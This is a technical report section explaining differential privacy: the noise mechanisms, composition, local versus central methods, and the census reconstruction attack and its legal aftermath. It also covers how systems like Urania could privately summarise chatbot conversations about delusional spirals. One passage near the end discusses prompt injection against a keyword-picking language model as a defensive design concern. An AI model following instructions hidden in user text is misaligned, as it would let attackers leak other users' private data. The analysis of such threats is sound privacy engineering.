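Differential privacy (DP) is a property of the procedure that produces a published result. The procedure must involve chance, so that the same data can lead to different results. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular person's data. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

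Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small extra probability δ. The same limit applies to leaving the data out, because the definition also holds with the two datasets swapped. The factor e^ε is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

The US standards agency NIST wrote in a 2023 draft that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, and that the effect of larger values depends heavily on the situation. The final version is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

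Differential privacy limits only what a person's own data add to the result. Suppose a provider publishes a finding that people who chat for hours after midnight are unusually likely to show signs of mania. An employer who knows that a worker does this might draw a conclusion about the worker's mental health. Differential privacy does not prevent this inference, because the finding would have been almost the same without that worker's conversations.

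### Adding noise to a count

The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number that is usually close to zero. The probability density of the number x is

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b)

where b, the scale, determines how widely the numbers spread. If the true count rises by one, the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b to 1/ε therefore meets the definition exactly, with a δ of zero. If one person can change the count by up to Δ, which is called the *sensitivity*, b has to be Δ/ε.

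The employer in the earlier example receives a monthly count of distressed users on its company account. If it already knows that only one employee could be in distress, the true count is 1 or 0. With an ε of 1, the noisy count it receives might be 1.8 or −0.6. If it suspects the employee whenever that count is above 1.5, it will suspect them 30% of the time if they are distressed and 11% of the time if they are not. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.72, and no other rule could give a higher one. The employer also learns almost nothing about distress among its staff, which is unavoidable when it is asking about only one person.

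Anyone can do further calculations with the noisy count without weakening the privacy guarantee, a property called *post-processing*. For example, a provider can round the count, turn it into a percentage or apply the Rogan-Gladen correction for classifier errors. At 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, the correction divides by 0.899, which enlarges the noise by about 11%. If the recall and specificity figures come from the private data, the provider has to protect them too. Replacing negative counts with zero also preserves the guarantee, but it makes small counts too high on average.

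Publishing another result about the same people weakens the guarantee. If the employer could request the same count 100 times, with new noise each time, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the employer could easily tell a count of 1 from 0. *Composition* is the rule for adding up these privacy losses. Two results with ε values of 0.5 and 0.3 have a combined ε of at most 0.8, and their δ values add up as well. A provider can therefore set a total in advance, called a *privacy budget*, and divide it among the results it wants to publish. In NIST's example, ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each use up a budget of 1.

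Urania, the system that resisted the Cliopatra attack better than the copy of Clio did, uses both properties. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds up the ε values for grouping conversations, measuring the groups and choosing keywords. A language model then writes each summary from the protected keywords alone, which adds nothing to the total ε.

### The count from Anthropic's study

Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential corresponds to 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations. If Anthropic had added Laplace noise to that count, with an ε of 1 for each conversation, the noise would have been between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, because the chance of noise outside that range is e^−3, or about 5%.

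The count was already much less certain than that. Another random sample of the same size would probably have given a count up to 66 higher or lower (1.96 × √1,140), even with no change in how people used Claude. Classifier error is usually a bigger problem. If the classifier's specificity were off by 0.01 percentage points, the count would change by about 150.

With single conversations as the privacy unit, however, a delusional spiral of 21 conversations would have a total ε of 21, and e^21 is more than a billion. To protect all of one person's conversations, the provider has to limit how many each person can contribute and increase the noise in proportion. With a limit of 50, the noise has a scale of 50 and a standard deviation of about 71. Its 95% range is ±150, or 13% of the count, which is wider than the sampling error but still narrow enough to show whether the rate had doubled.

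Counting at most 50 severe conversations per person introduces its own error, because someone with 80 would be counted as having 50. A lower limit would reduce the noise but further undercount the heaviest users, who may be the worst affected. Applying a limit also requires the provider to know which conversations came from the same person, so a stronger privacy guarantee for the published figure can require more linking of records inside the company.

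Counting affected users instead of conversations avoids most of the noise. Each person adds at most one to the total, however much they write, so a provider can protect all of that person's conversations with noise of ±3. But the count no longer shows whether someone had one harmful conversation or forty.

The provider can also publish a separate count for each country without using more of the privacy budget, as long as each person is counted in only one country. The noise is about ±3 in every country, which hardly matters for a count of 500 but makes a count of five almost useless. Publishing the same data again by age group would use more of the budget, because each person would affect two published counts.

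### A year of weekly counts

A provider that wants to notice a sudden rise will need to publish counts repeatedly, for example every week. If the guarantee covers single conversations, the privacy loss does not add up across weeks, because each conversation belongs to only one week. If the guarantee covers people, the loss adds up for anyone flagged in more than one week. At an ε of 1 per count, a person flagged every week for a year would have a total ε of 52, which would make the guarantee practically meaningless for them.

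The total is lower for people who are affected briefly. A three-week spiral like Allan Brooks's would affect only three or four weekly counts. A provider could limit everyone's total to 4 by including each person in at most four weekly counts a year, but it would then undercount long-lasting cases and have to keep a record of whom it had already counted.

The provider can instead fix the total ε for the year and add more noise to each count. The table assumes a total ε of 1 for everything a person writes that year.

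| What the provider publishes | Noise in each count (95%) |
|---|---|
| One yearly count of affected users | ±3 |
| 12 monthly counts of affected users | ±36 |
| 52 weekly counts of affected users | ±156 |
| 52 weekly counts of conversations, with up to 50 per user each week | ±7,800 |

If about 1,140 users were affected each week, noise of ±156 would hide small changes in that count but not a 50% jump. The weekly count of conversations would be useless at that size.

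More careful accounting can reduce the noise a little. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, restate an earlier result that k releases, each with the same ε and a δ of zero, have a combined ε of at most

kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

if the provider accepts a small overall δ of δ′. With a δ′ of one in a million, each of the 52 releases can have an ε of about 0.0255 instead of 0.0192, which reduces the noise from ±156 to ±118. The formula helps only when each release has a small ε. For 52 releases at an ε of 1 it gives 127, which is worse than simply adding them up. Kairouz and colleagues also derived the exact worst case, so nobody can find a better general rule that uses only the ε and δ of each release. Any further improvement has to come from knowing more about the noise, or from publishing less.

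### When each device adds its own noise

So far, the provider has known the true count and added noise before publishing it. This is *central* DP, and users have to trust the provider with their data. In *local* DP, each person's device adds noise to their answer before sending it, so the provider never receives a reliable answer from anyone.

The simplest local method, randomized response, comes from surveys about embarrassing or illegal behavior. Each person secretly flips a coin. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

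For an ε of exactly 1, a device has to send the true answer 73.1% of the time and the opposite answer 26.9% of the time. The provider can then estimate the total:

estimated cases = (number of "yes" answers − 0.269 × number of people) / 0.462

Suppose that 700 people in a group of one million show signs of psychosis or mania. Even with no cases, the provider would expect about 268,900 "yes" answers, because healthy users' answers are randomized too. The 700 real cases raise the expected number by only 323, which is less than the standard deviation of 443 due to chance, so the provider can't reliably distinguish 700 cases from none.

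The table compares the two methods at an ε of 1, with each conversation or user adding at most one to the count.

| Data | True cases | Central noise (95%) | Local noise (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million conversations | 1,140 | ±3 | ±2,300 |
| 1 million users | 700 | ±3 | ±1,900 |
| 800 million users | 560,000 | ±3 | ±53,000 |

For Sharma and colleagues' count, the local noise has a standard deviation of about 1,175, which is larger than the count itself, so a zero or even negative result would be unsurprising.

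The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users. Local noise grows with the square root of the number of people, while the number of cases grows in direct proportion, so the relative error shrinks as the group gets larger. Across 800 million users, the error is about 9.5%, which is good enough for a global estimate. But a provider would need roughly 720 million users to get within 10%, so it could not produce a comparably accurate figure for a single age group or most countries. Local DP also cannot correct classifier errors, which would already be in the devices' answers before they added noise.

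Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) give this loss of accuracy as the drawback of local DP in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, which describes the system Google built instead. That system adds noise centrally and enforces the privacy budget in software by limiting how many published results can use each upload from a device. Its privacy unit is a single upload, not a person.

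Local DP is also less useful for most current chatbots. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives the conversation anyway, so sending a noisy label from the user's phone would not hide what the user wrote. Local DP makes more sense for a chatbot that runs on the phone itself.

### Patterns that nobody has listed

Noise is enough to protect the counts if the provider chooses the categories before looking at the data. The provider then publishes a noisy count for every category, including the empty ones, so readers cannot tell from the list of categories whether any particular person was in the data.

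In discovery, by contrast, the categories themselves come from users' conversations. Suppose a system creates the category "believes traffic lights relay messages from a dead sister", and only one user has this belief. Adding noise to the count would not protect that user, because the category's name would already reveal that someone with this belief was in the data.

One solution is to add noise to each new category's count and publish only the categories whose noisy count reaches a threshold. Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, trace this method to earlier work on publishing search queries. The threshold has to be high enough that a category with a single user appears with a probability of at most δ. The chance that Laplace noise exceeds x is ½e^(−εx), so the threshold is

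1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, this is about 14. Desfontaines and colleagues also worked out the rule that gives every category the highest possible chance of appearing if each user belongs to only one category. The table gives the chances under both methods.

| Users in the category | Laplace noise and threshold | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
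| 5 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Even the best rule will almost never reveal a pattern that affects five people. If only a handful of ChatGPT's users were pasting a ritual text into new conversations, as one of Moore's participants did, a DP system would hide this by design, however important it was. Researchers could still learn of the pattern from donated logs and add it to a fixed list of patterns to count. But with noise of ±3, a count of five would be hard to tell from zero.

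A noisy threshold of 14 protects better against someone who creates fake accounts than the minimum group size of 50 in the Cliopatra tests, even though it is lower. If an attacker puts 13 accounts in a category with this threshold, the category will appear 16% of the time without the target and 44% of the time with them. The ratio is again 2.72, and adding more accounts can't raise it. However, the threshold protects only the category's name and count, so a summary written from the raw conversations would need its own protection.

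The threshold also rises if a user can be counted in several categories, as when a delusional spiral involves both romance and persecution. Desfontaines and colleagues recommend dividing the budget equally among the categories when each user can be in up to three. With three categories, the simple threshold rises from 14 to about 44 users.

Discovery also requires a δ above zero. A category with no users cannot appear, because the data contain no trace of it. If δ is zero, then under the definition a category with one user can appear with probability at most e^ε × 0, which is also zero. The same reasoning applies to two users, three users and so on, so no new category could appear. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) uses a newer variant of DP but still includes a δ in its definition for this reason.

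The value of δ deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can allow a complete failure of privacy. NIST notes that if δ is above 1/*n*, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's whole record from a dataset of *n* people and still satisfy the definition. By that standard, a δ of one in a million is too high for a dataset of 1.5 million conversations. If every conversation had its own category, one or two would probably appear in the published results. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises the threshold only from 14 users to 21.

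### The limit on singling someone out

The definition of DP also limits how well anyone can use a published result to identify a person. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain user is among the people counted, and decides in advance which results to treat as a "yes". Call that set of results S. The attacker's true-positive rate is the probability of a result in S when the person is in the data, and the false-positive rate is the probability of one when they are not. These are the two probabilities in the definition, so

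true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Kairouz and colleagues prove that DP is equivalent to this limit together with a matching one on missed cases:

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ

The limits apply to any attack, including one by someone who knows everything about all the other users. The table shows the highest true-positive rate the limits allow when δ is negligible.

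| ε | At a 5% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 14.8% |
| 25 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At an ε of 1, an attack that rarely makes false accusations will also rarely identify its target. At an ε of 25, the factor e^ε is about 72 billion, so the limits would allow an attack that almost always identified its target and made, on average, less than one false accusation if someone tried it on everyone on Earth.

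A high ε does not mean that such an attack exists, because the limits describe the worst case. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points to a growing literature that compares these guarantees with the actual success of known attacks. This evidence is useful, but a provider that uses an ε of 25 and counts on known attacks failing is relying on informal protection.

An auditor can use the same inequality to show that a system's guarantee is false, by running the system many times with and without a test record and measuring how often an attack reports that the record is present. If the attack has a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and δ is negligible, the real ε must be at least ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1. A provider that promised an ε of 1 would have a mistake in its software or its proof. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators*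 (2026) uses this reasoning to test programs that produce artificial network data. An audit like this can't confirm a guarantee, because a stronger attack might still disprove it.

The same limits apply when a provider wants to identify someone in order to help. Suppose it produced a list of users in crisis under DP, with an ε of 1 covering any change to one person's conversations. If the list included 80% of the people in crisis, it would also have to include at least 46% of everyone else. With ChatGPT's 800 million users in October 2025, the list would include about 365 million people who were not in crisis. A better classifier could not shorten it, because the guarantee prevents any one person's conversations from having much influence on the result. A useful warning has to depend almost entirely on one person's conversations, so a provider would have to send it outside the guarantee.

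## What the census and software telemetry showed

The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with differential privacy. Google, Apple and Microsoft have used it since the mid-2010s for *telemetry*, the usage reports that software sends back. The Bureau added noise centrally, to millions of small counts, while the companies at first had each device add its own.

### The attack that changed the census

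Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010, its main protection was swapping, which exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret.

The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, or nearly 500 for every resident, according to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). Many describe a single census block, which may have only one inhabitant. Each statistic is an equation that the true records must satisfy, and with enough equations an attacker can solve for the records.

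Suppose a census block has three residents. One table shows that its only Asian resident is a woman, and another shows that its only woman is 34. An attacker can combine the tables to infer that a 34-year-old Asian woman lives there, then find her name in a commercial database of names, addresses, sexes and ages. The attacker has then learned her race, which the database did not contain.

Bureau staff tried this on their own publications. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct records with each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then matched the records to commercial data and checked the results against the confidential responses. They could reidentify more than 52 million people this way, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) recounts. An attacker with an accurate outside list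 of names could have reidentified 179 million, or 58% of the population.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. They invented residents with random ages and sexes and gave each one the most common race and ethnicity on the block. About 41% of these invented people matched a real resident on all four details, compared with 46% in the Bureau's reconstruction. Muralidhar added in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) that many different sets of records could fit the same tables, and that each set would attach different identities to the records.

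The Bureau's 2023 paper answers both objections for part of the population. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction is perfect. Within these blocks, the researchers looked at 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from their block's most common combination. They inferred these people's census responses with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common combination would have been wrong every time. The overall match rate proved little, as the critics said, but the attack did threaten people whose race and ethnicity set them apart from their neighbors.

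### How the TopDown algorithm works

The Bureau had decided in 2017 that its older protections would not be enough for 2020. Its replacement for the redistricting file, the data that states use to draw voting districts, is the TopDown algorithm, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe. It works in three steps:

1. The software counts people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and voting age for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, and adds random noise to each count.
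2. Starting with the nation, it looks for whole numbers, none below zero, that are as close as possible to the noisy counts. It then divides the national figures among the states, the state figures among the counties, and so on down to the blocks, so that everything adds up.
3. It writes an artificial record for each person and housing unit, and the Bureau builds its tables from these records.

The Bureau added no noise to some figures, which it calls *invariants*. It kept exact counts of each state's total population, the housing units in each block, and facilities such as prisons and dormitories. State totals determine seats in Congress, so keeping them exact prevented the noise from moving a seat from one state to another. In 2010, the Bureau had also kept the total and voting-age populations of every block exact.

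A committee of Bureau officials set the privacy budget as a policy decision, according to slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). The Bureau released trial versions with ε values of 4.5 and 12.2, and in June 2021, after complaints about accuracy, it chose 19.61. Of this, 17.14 covers the data on people and 2.47 the data on housing units, with a δ of one in ten billion. Later products from the same census used more budget.

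The 19.61 is less precise than it looks. The Bureau did its accounting in a variant of differential privacy with a parameter called ρ, which was 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing. An upper limit on ε follows from

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The Bureau converted each part's ρ value separately, with a slightly tighter formula, and added the results. Adding the two ρ values first and then using the formula above gives about 18.2 for the same noise.

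Either way, the formal limit is weak. An ε of 17.14 allows one person's data to multiply the probability of a result by about 28 million. But that limit is for an attacker exploiting every level at once, and the Bureau spread the budget for people unevenly:

| Geographic level | Share of the ρ for people |
|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% |
| State | 35.1% |
| County | 10.9% |
| Tract | 16.8% |
| Block group | 30.6% |
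| Block | 4.0% |

If an attacker knows everything about someone except which block in their block group they live in, only the block-level counts can help the attacker find it. The share of the privacy budget spent on those counts corresponds to an ε of about 3.2, so the guarantee is much stronger for a person's block than for their state.

### Errors in small places

The noise produced some absurd results. Michael Wines reported in *The New York Times* in 2022 that the census listed 14 people living on a Chicago block that consists of a bend in the river. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks into larger areas, where random errors largely cancel out.

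Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. Because the software can't publish negative counts, it tends to raise very small ones, and it has to lower larger ones to keep the totals consistent. The published count for a town's largest group may therefore be slightly too low, while the counts for groups with almost no members may be too high.

Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020) tested an early trial version of differential privacy for the census in *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States*. It changed the counts of racial and ethnic minorities dramatically in small and less urban areas, enough to distort comparisons of their death rates. A death rate divides deaths by population, so in a group of only a few dozen people, a modest error in the population count can falsely suggest a health crisis or hide a real one.

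*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that the version with an ε of 12.2 systematically undercounted precincts with a mix of races or parties compared with more uniform ones. The paper attributed this partly to the Bureau's accuracy target. In places with 500 or more people, the Bureau wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share to be within five percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time. This was a reasonable target, but it gave less priority to the second- and third-largest groups.

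Other researchers were less worried. *Census TopDown* (2022) used reconstructed data from Texas and found that mapmakers could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations and detect racially polarized voting. The Bureau also pointed out that critics were comparing its trial data with published 2010 figures that swapping had already altered, so some of the differences were errors in the old data.

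In 2023 the Bureau released the noisy counts from before the second step, which gave Kenny and colleagues better evidence. In *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), they concluded that those counts were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The second step reduced the noise so much that the final data were about as accurate as swapped data. Errors from either method were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but they could be substantial in places with few people.

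Those other errors can be very large. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026) notes that the Bureau's own follow-up survey suggested it had missed about 3.5% of Florida's population. That is more than 700,000 people, and the Bureau had added no noise to the state's total.

### Lawsuits, Congress and the 2030 census

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting file, and 16 other states supported the suit. In June, a federal court refused to block the method. Alabama dropped the case, and the Bureau released the data in August.

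America First Legal, a conservative group, brought a second challenge in September 2025 on behalf of Republican organizations in Florida. The court dismissed it in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. They revised their complaint to focus on imputation, the Bureau's method of filling in missing people, but the court dismissed that complaint on July 7 for both lateness and lack of standing. The Supreme Court docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) lists the appeal for the justices' conference of November 13 but records no decision as of late November.

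*H.R. 5156* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban the Census Bureau from using differential privacy starting six months after it became law. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Senator Jim Banks also attacked the method in an October 2025 letter, which asked the Commerce Department to investigate errors that he said might have shifted seats in Congress.

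On June 4, 2026, before Congress acted, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from all new statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Staff should now prefer *coarsening*, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or using wider age ranges. As a last resort, they may use *suppression*, or withholding figures. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and will leave the 2020 figures unchanged.

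Damien Desfontaines, the privacy consultant who criticized Clio, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the order will reduce either privacy or usefulness, and possibly both. The attack involves solving a system of equations, which is much easier when every published number is exact. Coarsening and suppression can prevent the attack only if an agency publishes few statistics, all about large groups. Desfontaines also says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it preserved the most accuracy of the methods that stopped the attack.

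Some of the problems he predicted have already appeared. The Bureau has delayed results from the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey. In August, officials conceded they will have to withdraw entire data sets, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One official said that small groups are the hardest to protect and "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance".

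Supporters of the ban say that noise makes official figures less accurate and less trustworthy. Some also object to the privacy itself. Differential privacy is designed to prevent inferences about individuals, and the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, complained that the method would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship.

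### Noise on every device

The local telemetry designs that companies tried first had no equivalent of the Bureau's trusted staff. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google introduced in Chrome, partly to find out whether unwanted software was changing people's home pages. The browser turns the address of the home page into a row of bits, changes some of them at random, and stores the result. Each time it reports to Google, it randomizes the stored bits again.

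The stored copy prevents Google from recovering the true address by averaging a user's reports over several months, which would be possible if every report used completely fresh noise. Averaging now reveals only the first randomized version.

To read the results, Google adds up the bits from all browsers and checks which addresses on a list of candidates best explain the totals. About 14 million reports revealed 31 unexpected home page domains. RAPPOR could find common problems, but it could not distinguish less common addresses from the noise, and Google could recognize only addresses already on the list.

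Microsoft used a similar idea in Windows to estimate how long people spend in each app, as Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin explain in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017). For each app, a computer sends a single bit, which is more likely to be 1 the longer the person has used the app. Windows also stores and reuses its randomized answers. This works well while a person's habits are steady, but a large change in habits can change the stored answer, which reveals that something happened. Microsoft randomly flips some answers to obscure when the change happened. Revealing that a change occurred would be a serious weakness for mental health labels, because the sensitive fact is often that a person's condition has changed.

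Apple began using local differential privacy in 2016 to learn about things such as popular emoji and new words. Apple's Differential Privacy Team described the system in *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017), but outsiders had already examined the software by then. Tang, Korolova and colleagues found in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) that each item a Mac sent had an ε of 1 or 2. But a Mac could send several items for each of four features, and its privacy budget was renewed every day.

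| What the guarantee covers | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| One item sent from a Mac | 1 or 2 |
| Everything a Mac sends in a day for the four features | 16 |
| Everything it sends in 30 days | 480 |

Apple disputed the way the researchers added up the losses. It said it did not link a person's reports across features and that it removed identifying information. These measures probably made the system safer in practice than the totals suggest, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover a promise not to link records.

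### Moving the noise to the total

Adding noise on each user's device hides rare events in all but the largest groups. Raising ε reduces the noise but weakens the privacy guarantee. Companies therefore began to look for ways to get the accuracy of adding noise centrally without collecting everyone's answers.

In *Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017), Google researchers proposed an intermediary that removes identifying information from devices' reports and shuffles them before anyone analyzes them. If an attacker can't tell which report came from whom, each device can add less noise for the same protection. But the intermediary has to be honest, because only the noise added on users' devices, which gives weaker protection, shields them from anyone who sees the reports before shuffling.

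*Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to let a server learn the sum of many answers but none of the individual ones. Each device adds too little noise to hide its own answer, but the combined noise hides any one person's contribution to the sum. The result can be almost as accurate as if a central server had added the noise. But if many devices drop out, or an attacker controls them and leaves out their noise, the remaining noise may be too small, so designers have to add extra.

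During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used a related method to measure how well their exposure-warning apps worked. Phones split each report between two organizations, neither of which could read it alone. Google's more recent system instead adds the noise inside protected hardware.

All these methods protect a number that the device can calculate. They suit emoji use and crash reports, which a phone can record directly. A chatbot provider would first need a classifier to detect signs of psychological harm, running either on the phone or on a server that already has the conversation.

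### What Apple can learn about AI prompts

In April 2025, Apple described a newer use of differential privacy in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Apple wanted to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, without collecting what people write. Only devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics take part.

Apple's Genmoji feature draws custom emoji from written requests. Apple polls randomly selected devices for a particular fragment of a request, and each device sends back a noisy answer without an identifier. Apple sets the noise so that a term becomes visible only after hundreds of people have used it. Apple might learn that many people ask for a dinosaur in a cowboy hat, but it would not see a request that only one person has made.

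Longer texts need another approach because two people almost never write the same email. Apple has a language model write many artificial messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and converts each into an embedding, like those Clio uses to group conversations. Participating devices compare these embeddings with a few of the owner's recent emails, which never leave the device, and send Apple a noisy report of which artificial message is closest. Apple learns which messages the devices report most often and uses them to write more realistic test data.

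To adapt this to delusional spirals, a chatbot provider could write artificial descriptions, such as "the user believes that neighbors are signaling with their porch lights", and check which ones most resemble real conversations. This would show which known themes are common without anyone reading a conversation.

This method would be poor at detecting new harms. The device must choose from the messages it receives, so it would count a belief that nobody at the company had imagined under the closest description. Even a good match would not show whether the user was sincere or writing a novel, or whether the chatbot had encouraged the belief. And if people in a spiral were less likely to share analytics, perhaps because they feared surveillance, the results would underrepresent them.

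### Choosing what should be accurate

The census committee had to decide whether states, towns or blocks should get the most accurate figures. A chatbot provider would have to make the same choice among countries, languages and age groups, and the default can easily favor the largest groups.

Suppose 1,140 users show severe signs in a month, and 40 of them write in Portuguese. The provider has a privacy budget (ε) of 1 to divide between the overall count and a breakdown by language, which counts each user under only one language.

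| ε for the total / for the languages | Noise in the total (95%) | Noise in the Portuguese count (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | ±4, or 0.3% | ±15, or 37% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | ±6, or 0.5% | ±6, or 15% |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | ±15, or 1.3% | ±4, or 9% |

Giving most of the budget to the languages hardly affects the total, but it turns a nearly useless Portuguese figure into a useful one. A provider that checked only the accuracy of its headline rate would not notice this improvement.

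The provider also has to avoid the census's problem with negative numbers. If 200 small countries have no cases and the provider replaces every negative count with zero, noise with an ε of 1 will add about half a case per country on average, or about 100 in total. Publishing the negative numbers looks odd, but it lets researchers add up many small counts without this bias. The provider could also publish a tidier version for general readers, as long as it labels the two clearly.

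Coarsening alone would not solve these problems. Suppose a provider publishes exact counts but withholds any below ten. If it reports 58 affected users in Ireland and 57 in Ireland outside one small county, anyone can subtract to learn that the county has one affected user. The rule would allow both figures because it applies to each one separately.

Apple's figures show that readers need to know what a published ε covers. The provider should also state the privacy unit, the period, the δ, the total ε across all releases, and any figures it published without added noise. Outsiders should be able to check the software too, because Apple's daily total became public only after researchers reverse-engineered the code.

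Readers need to see the error reported alongside each result. The Census Bureau never disclosed how much swapping had distorted earlier data, so many users treated those figures as exact. When it published its new method and parameters, users could no longer overlook the errors, and some concluded that differential privacy had introduced error into figures that used to be correct. A provider can avoid some of this confusion by explaining the noise before it first releases figures that people will rely on.

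For harm counts, explaining only the noise added for privacy would be misleading, because classifier errors can be much larger. Census records also contain mistakes, but most census categories are things people can report about themselves, such as their age and where they live. People don't report that they are in a delusional spiral, so a classifier has to infer it from their conversations.

The law also requires the Bureau to give states detailed population figures for drawing districts, whereas most chatbot providers could choose to publish one number a year for each large country. With so few statistics, they could set an ε of 1 or lower to cover everything a person writes and lose almost no accuracy. The census's ε of 19.61 is a poor precedent for a company that needs only a few dozen numbers, because the Bureau had to accept a weak formal guarantee to publish billions.

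## Writing summaries under differential privacy

Like Clio, Google's Urania is designed to produce short descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but it uses differential privacy instead of Clio's informal protections. To do this, it discards almost all of the text before a model writes any description.

### From conversations to keywords

Like Clio, Urania has a language model summarize each conversation, in this case in one sentence of up to 20 words, and converts the summary into an embedding. The remaining steps are different:

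1. A DP version of k-means chooses the centers of the groups. The software assigns each conversation to the nearest center but never releases the assignments.
2. The software adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a cut-off.
3. It draws a random sample of conversations from each remaining group. For each one, a language model picks up to five relevant keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
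4. The software counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to every count, including the zeros, and keeps the keywords with the highest results.
5. A language model writes a name and a two-sentence description of the group from those keywords alone.

Suppose many users believe that their neighbors are signaling with porch lights. If the list contains "neighbors" and "surveillance", Urania's summary might describe users who worry that their neighbors are watching them. The summary could mention the lights only if "lights" were also on the list.

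The users' conversations affect the description only through the centers, the group sizes and the keyword counts. Each of these has its own ε, and Liu and colleagues prove that the total is simply the sum:

total ε = ε for centers + ε for sizes + ε for keyword counts

Each conversation belongs to only one group, so counting keywords in 3,000 groups uses no more of the privacy budget than counting them in one. But a conversation can change five keyword counts at once, so the noise added to each count needs a scale of 5/ε.

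The proof doesn't depend on how well the language models behave. The model that picks keywords may choose badly or follow an instruction hidden in a user's message, but it handles only one conversation at a time. As long as the software rejects anything beyond five words from the list, each conversation can change at most five counts, by one each. The model that writes the description never receives any user's text, so its output is post-processing, and a prompt injection cannot make it repeat someone's medical history.

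The proof would no longer apply if engineers put several conversations into one prompt to save money, because one user's text could then change the keywords chosen for another user's conversation. A model trained on the same conversations could also reveal something it had memorized.

A differential privacy guarantee with a large ε rules out very little, so Knop and Liu (2025) overstate the protection when they write in a blog post, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, that the guarantee "makes it impossible for the LLM to reveal sensitive data".

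A private description can still be inaccurate. A model that receives "neighbors", "lights" and "surveillance" could easily write about home security. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), which compares a newer method with a Urania-style one, tells the model not to invent examples, names or quotations. That instruction may help, but the keywords don't contain enough information to show whether the conversations were about home security.

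### Where the keyword list comes from

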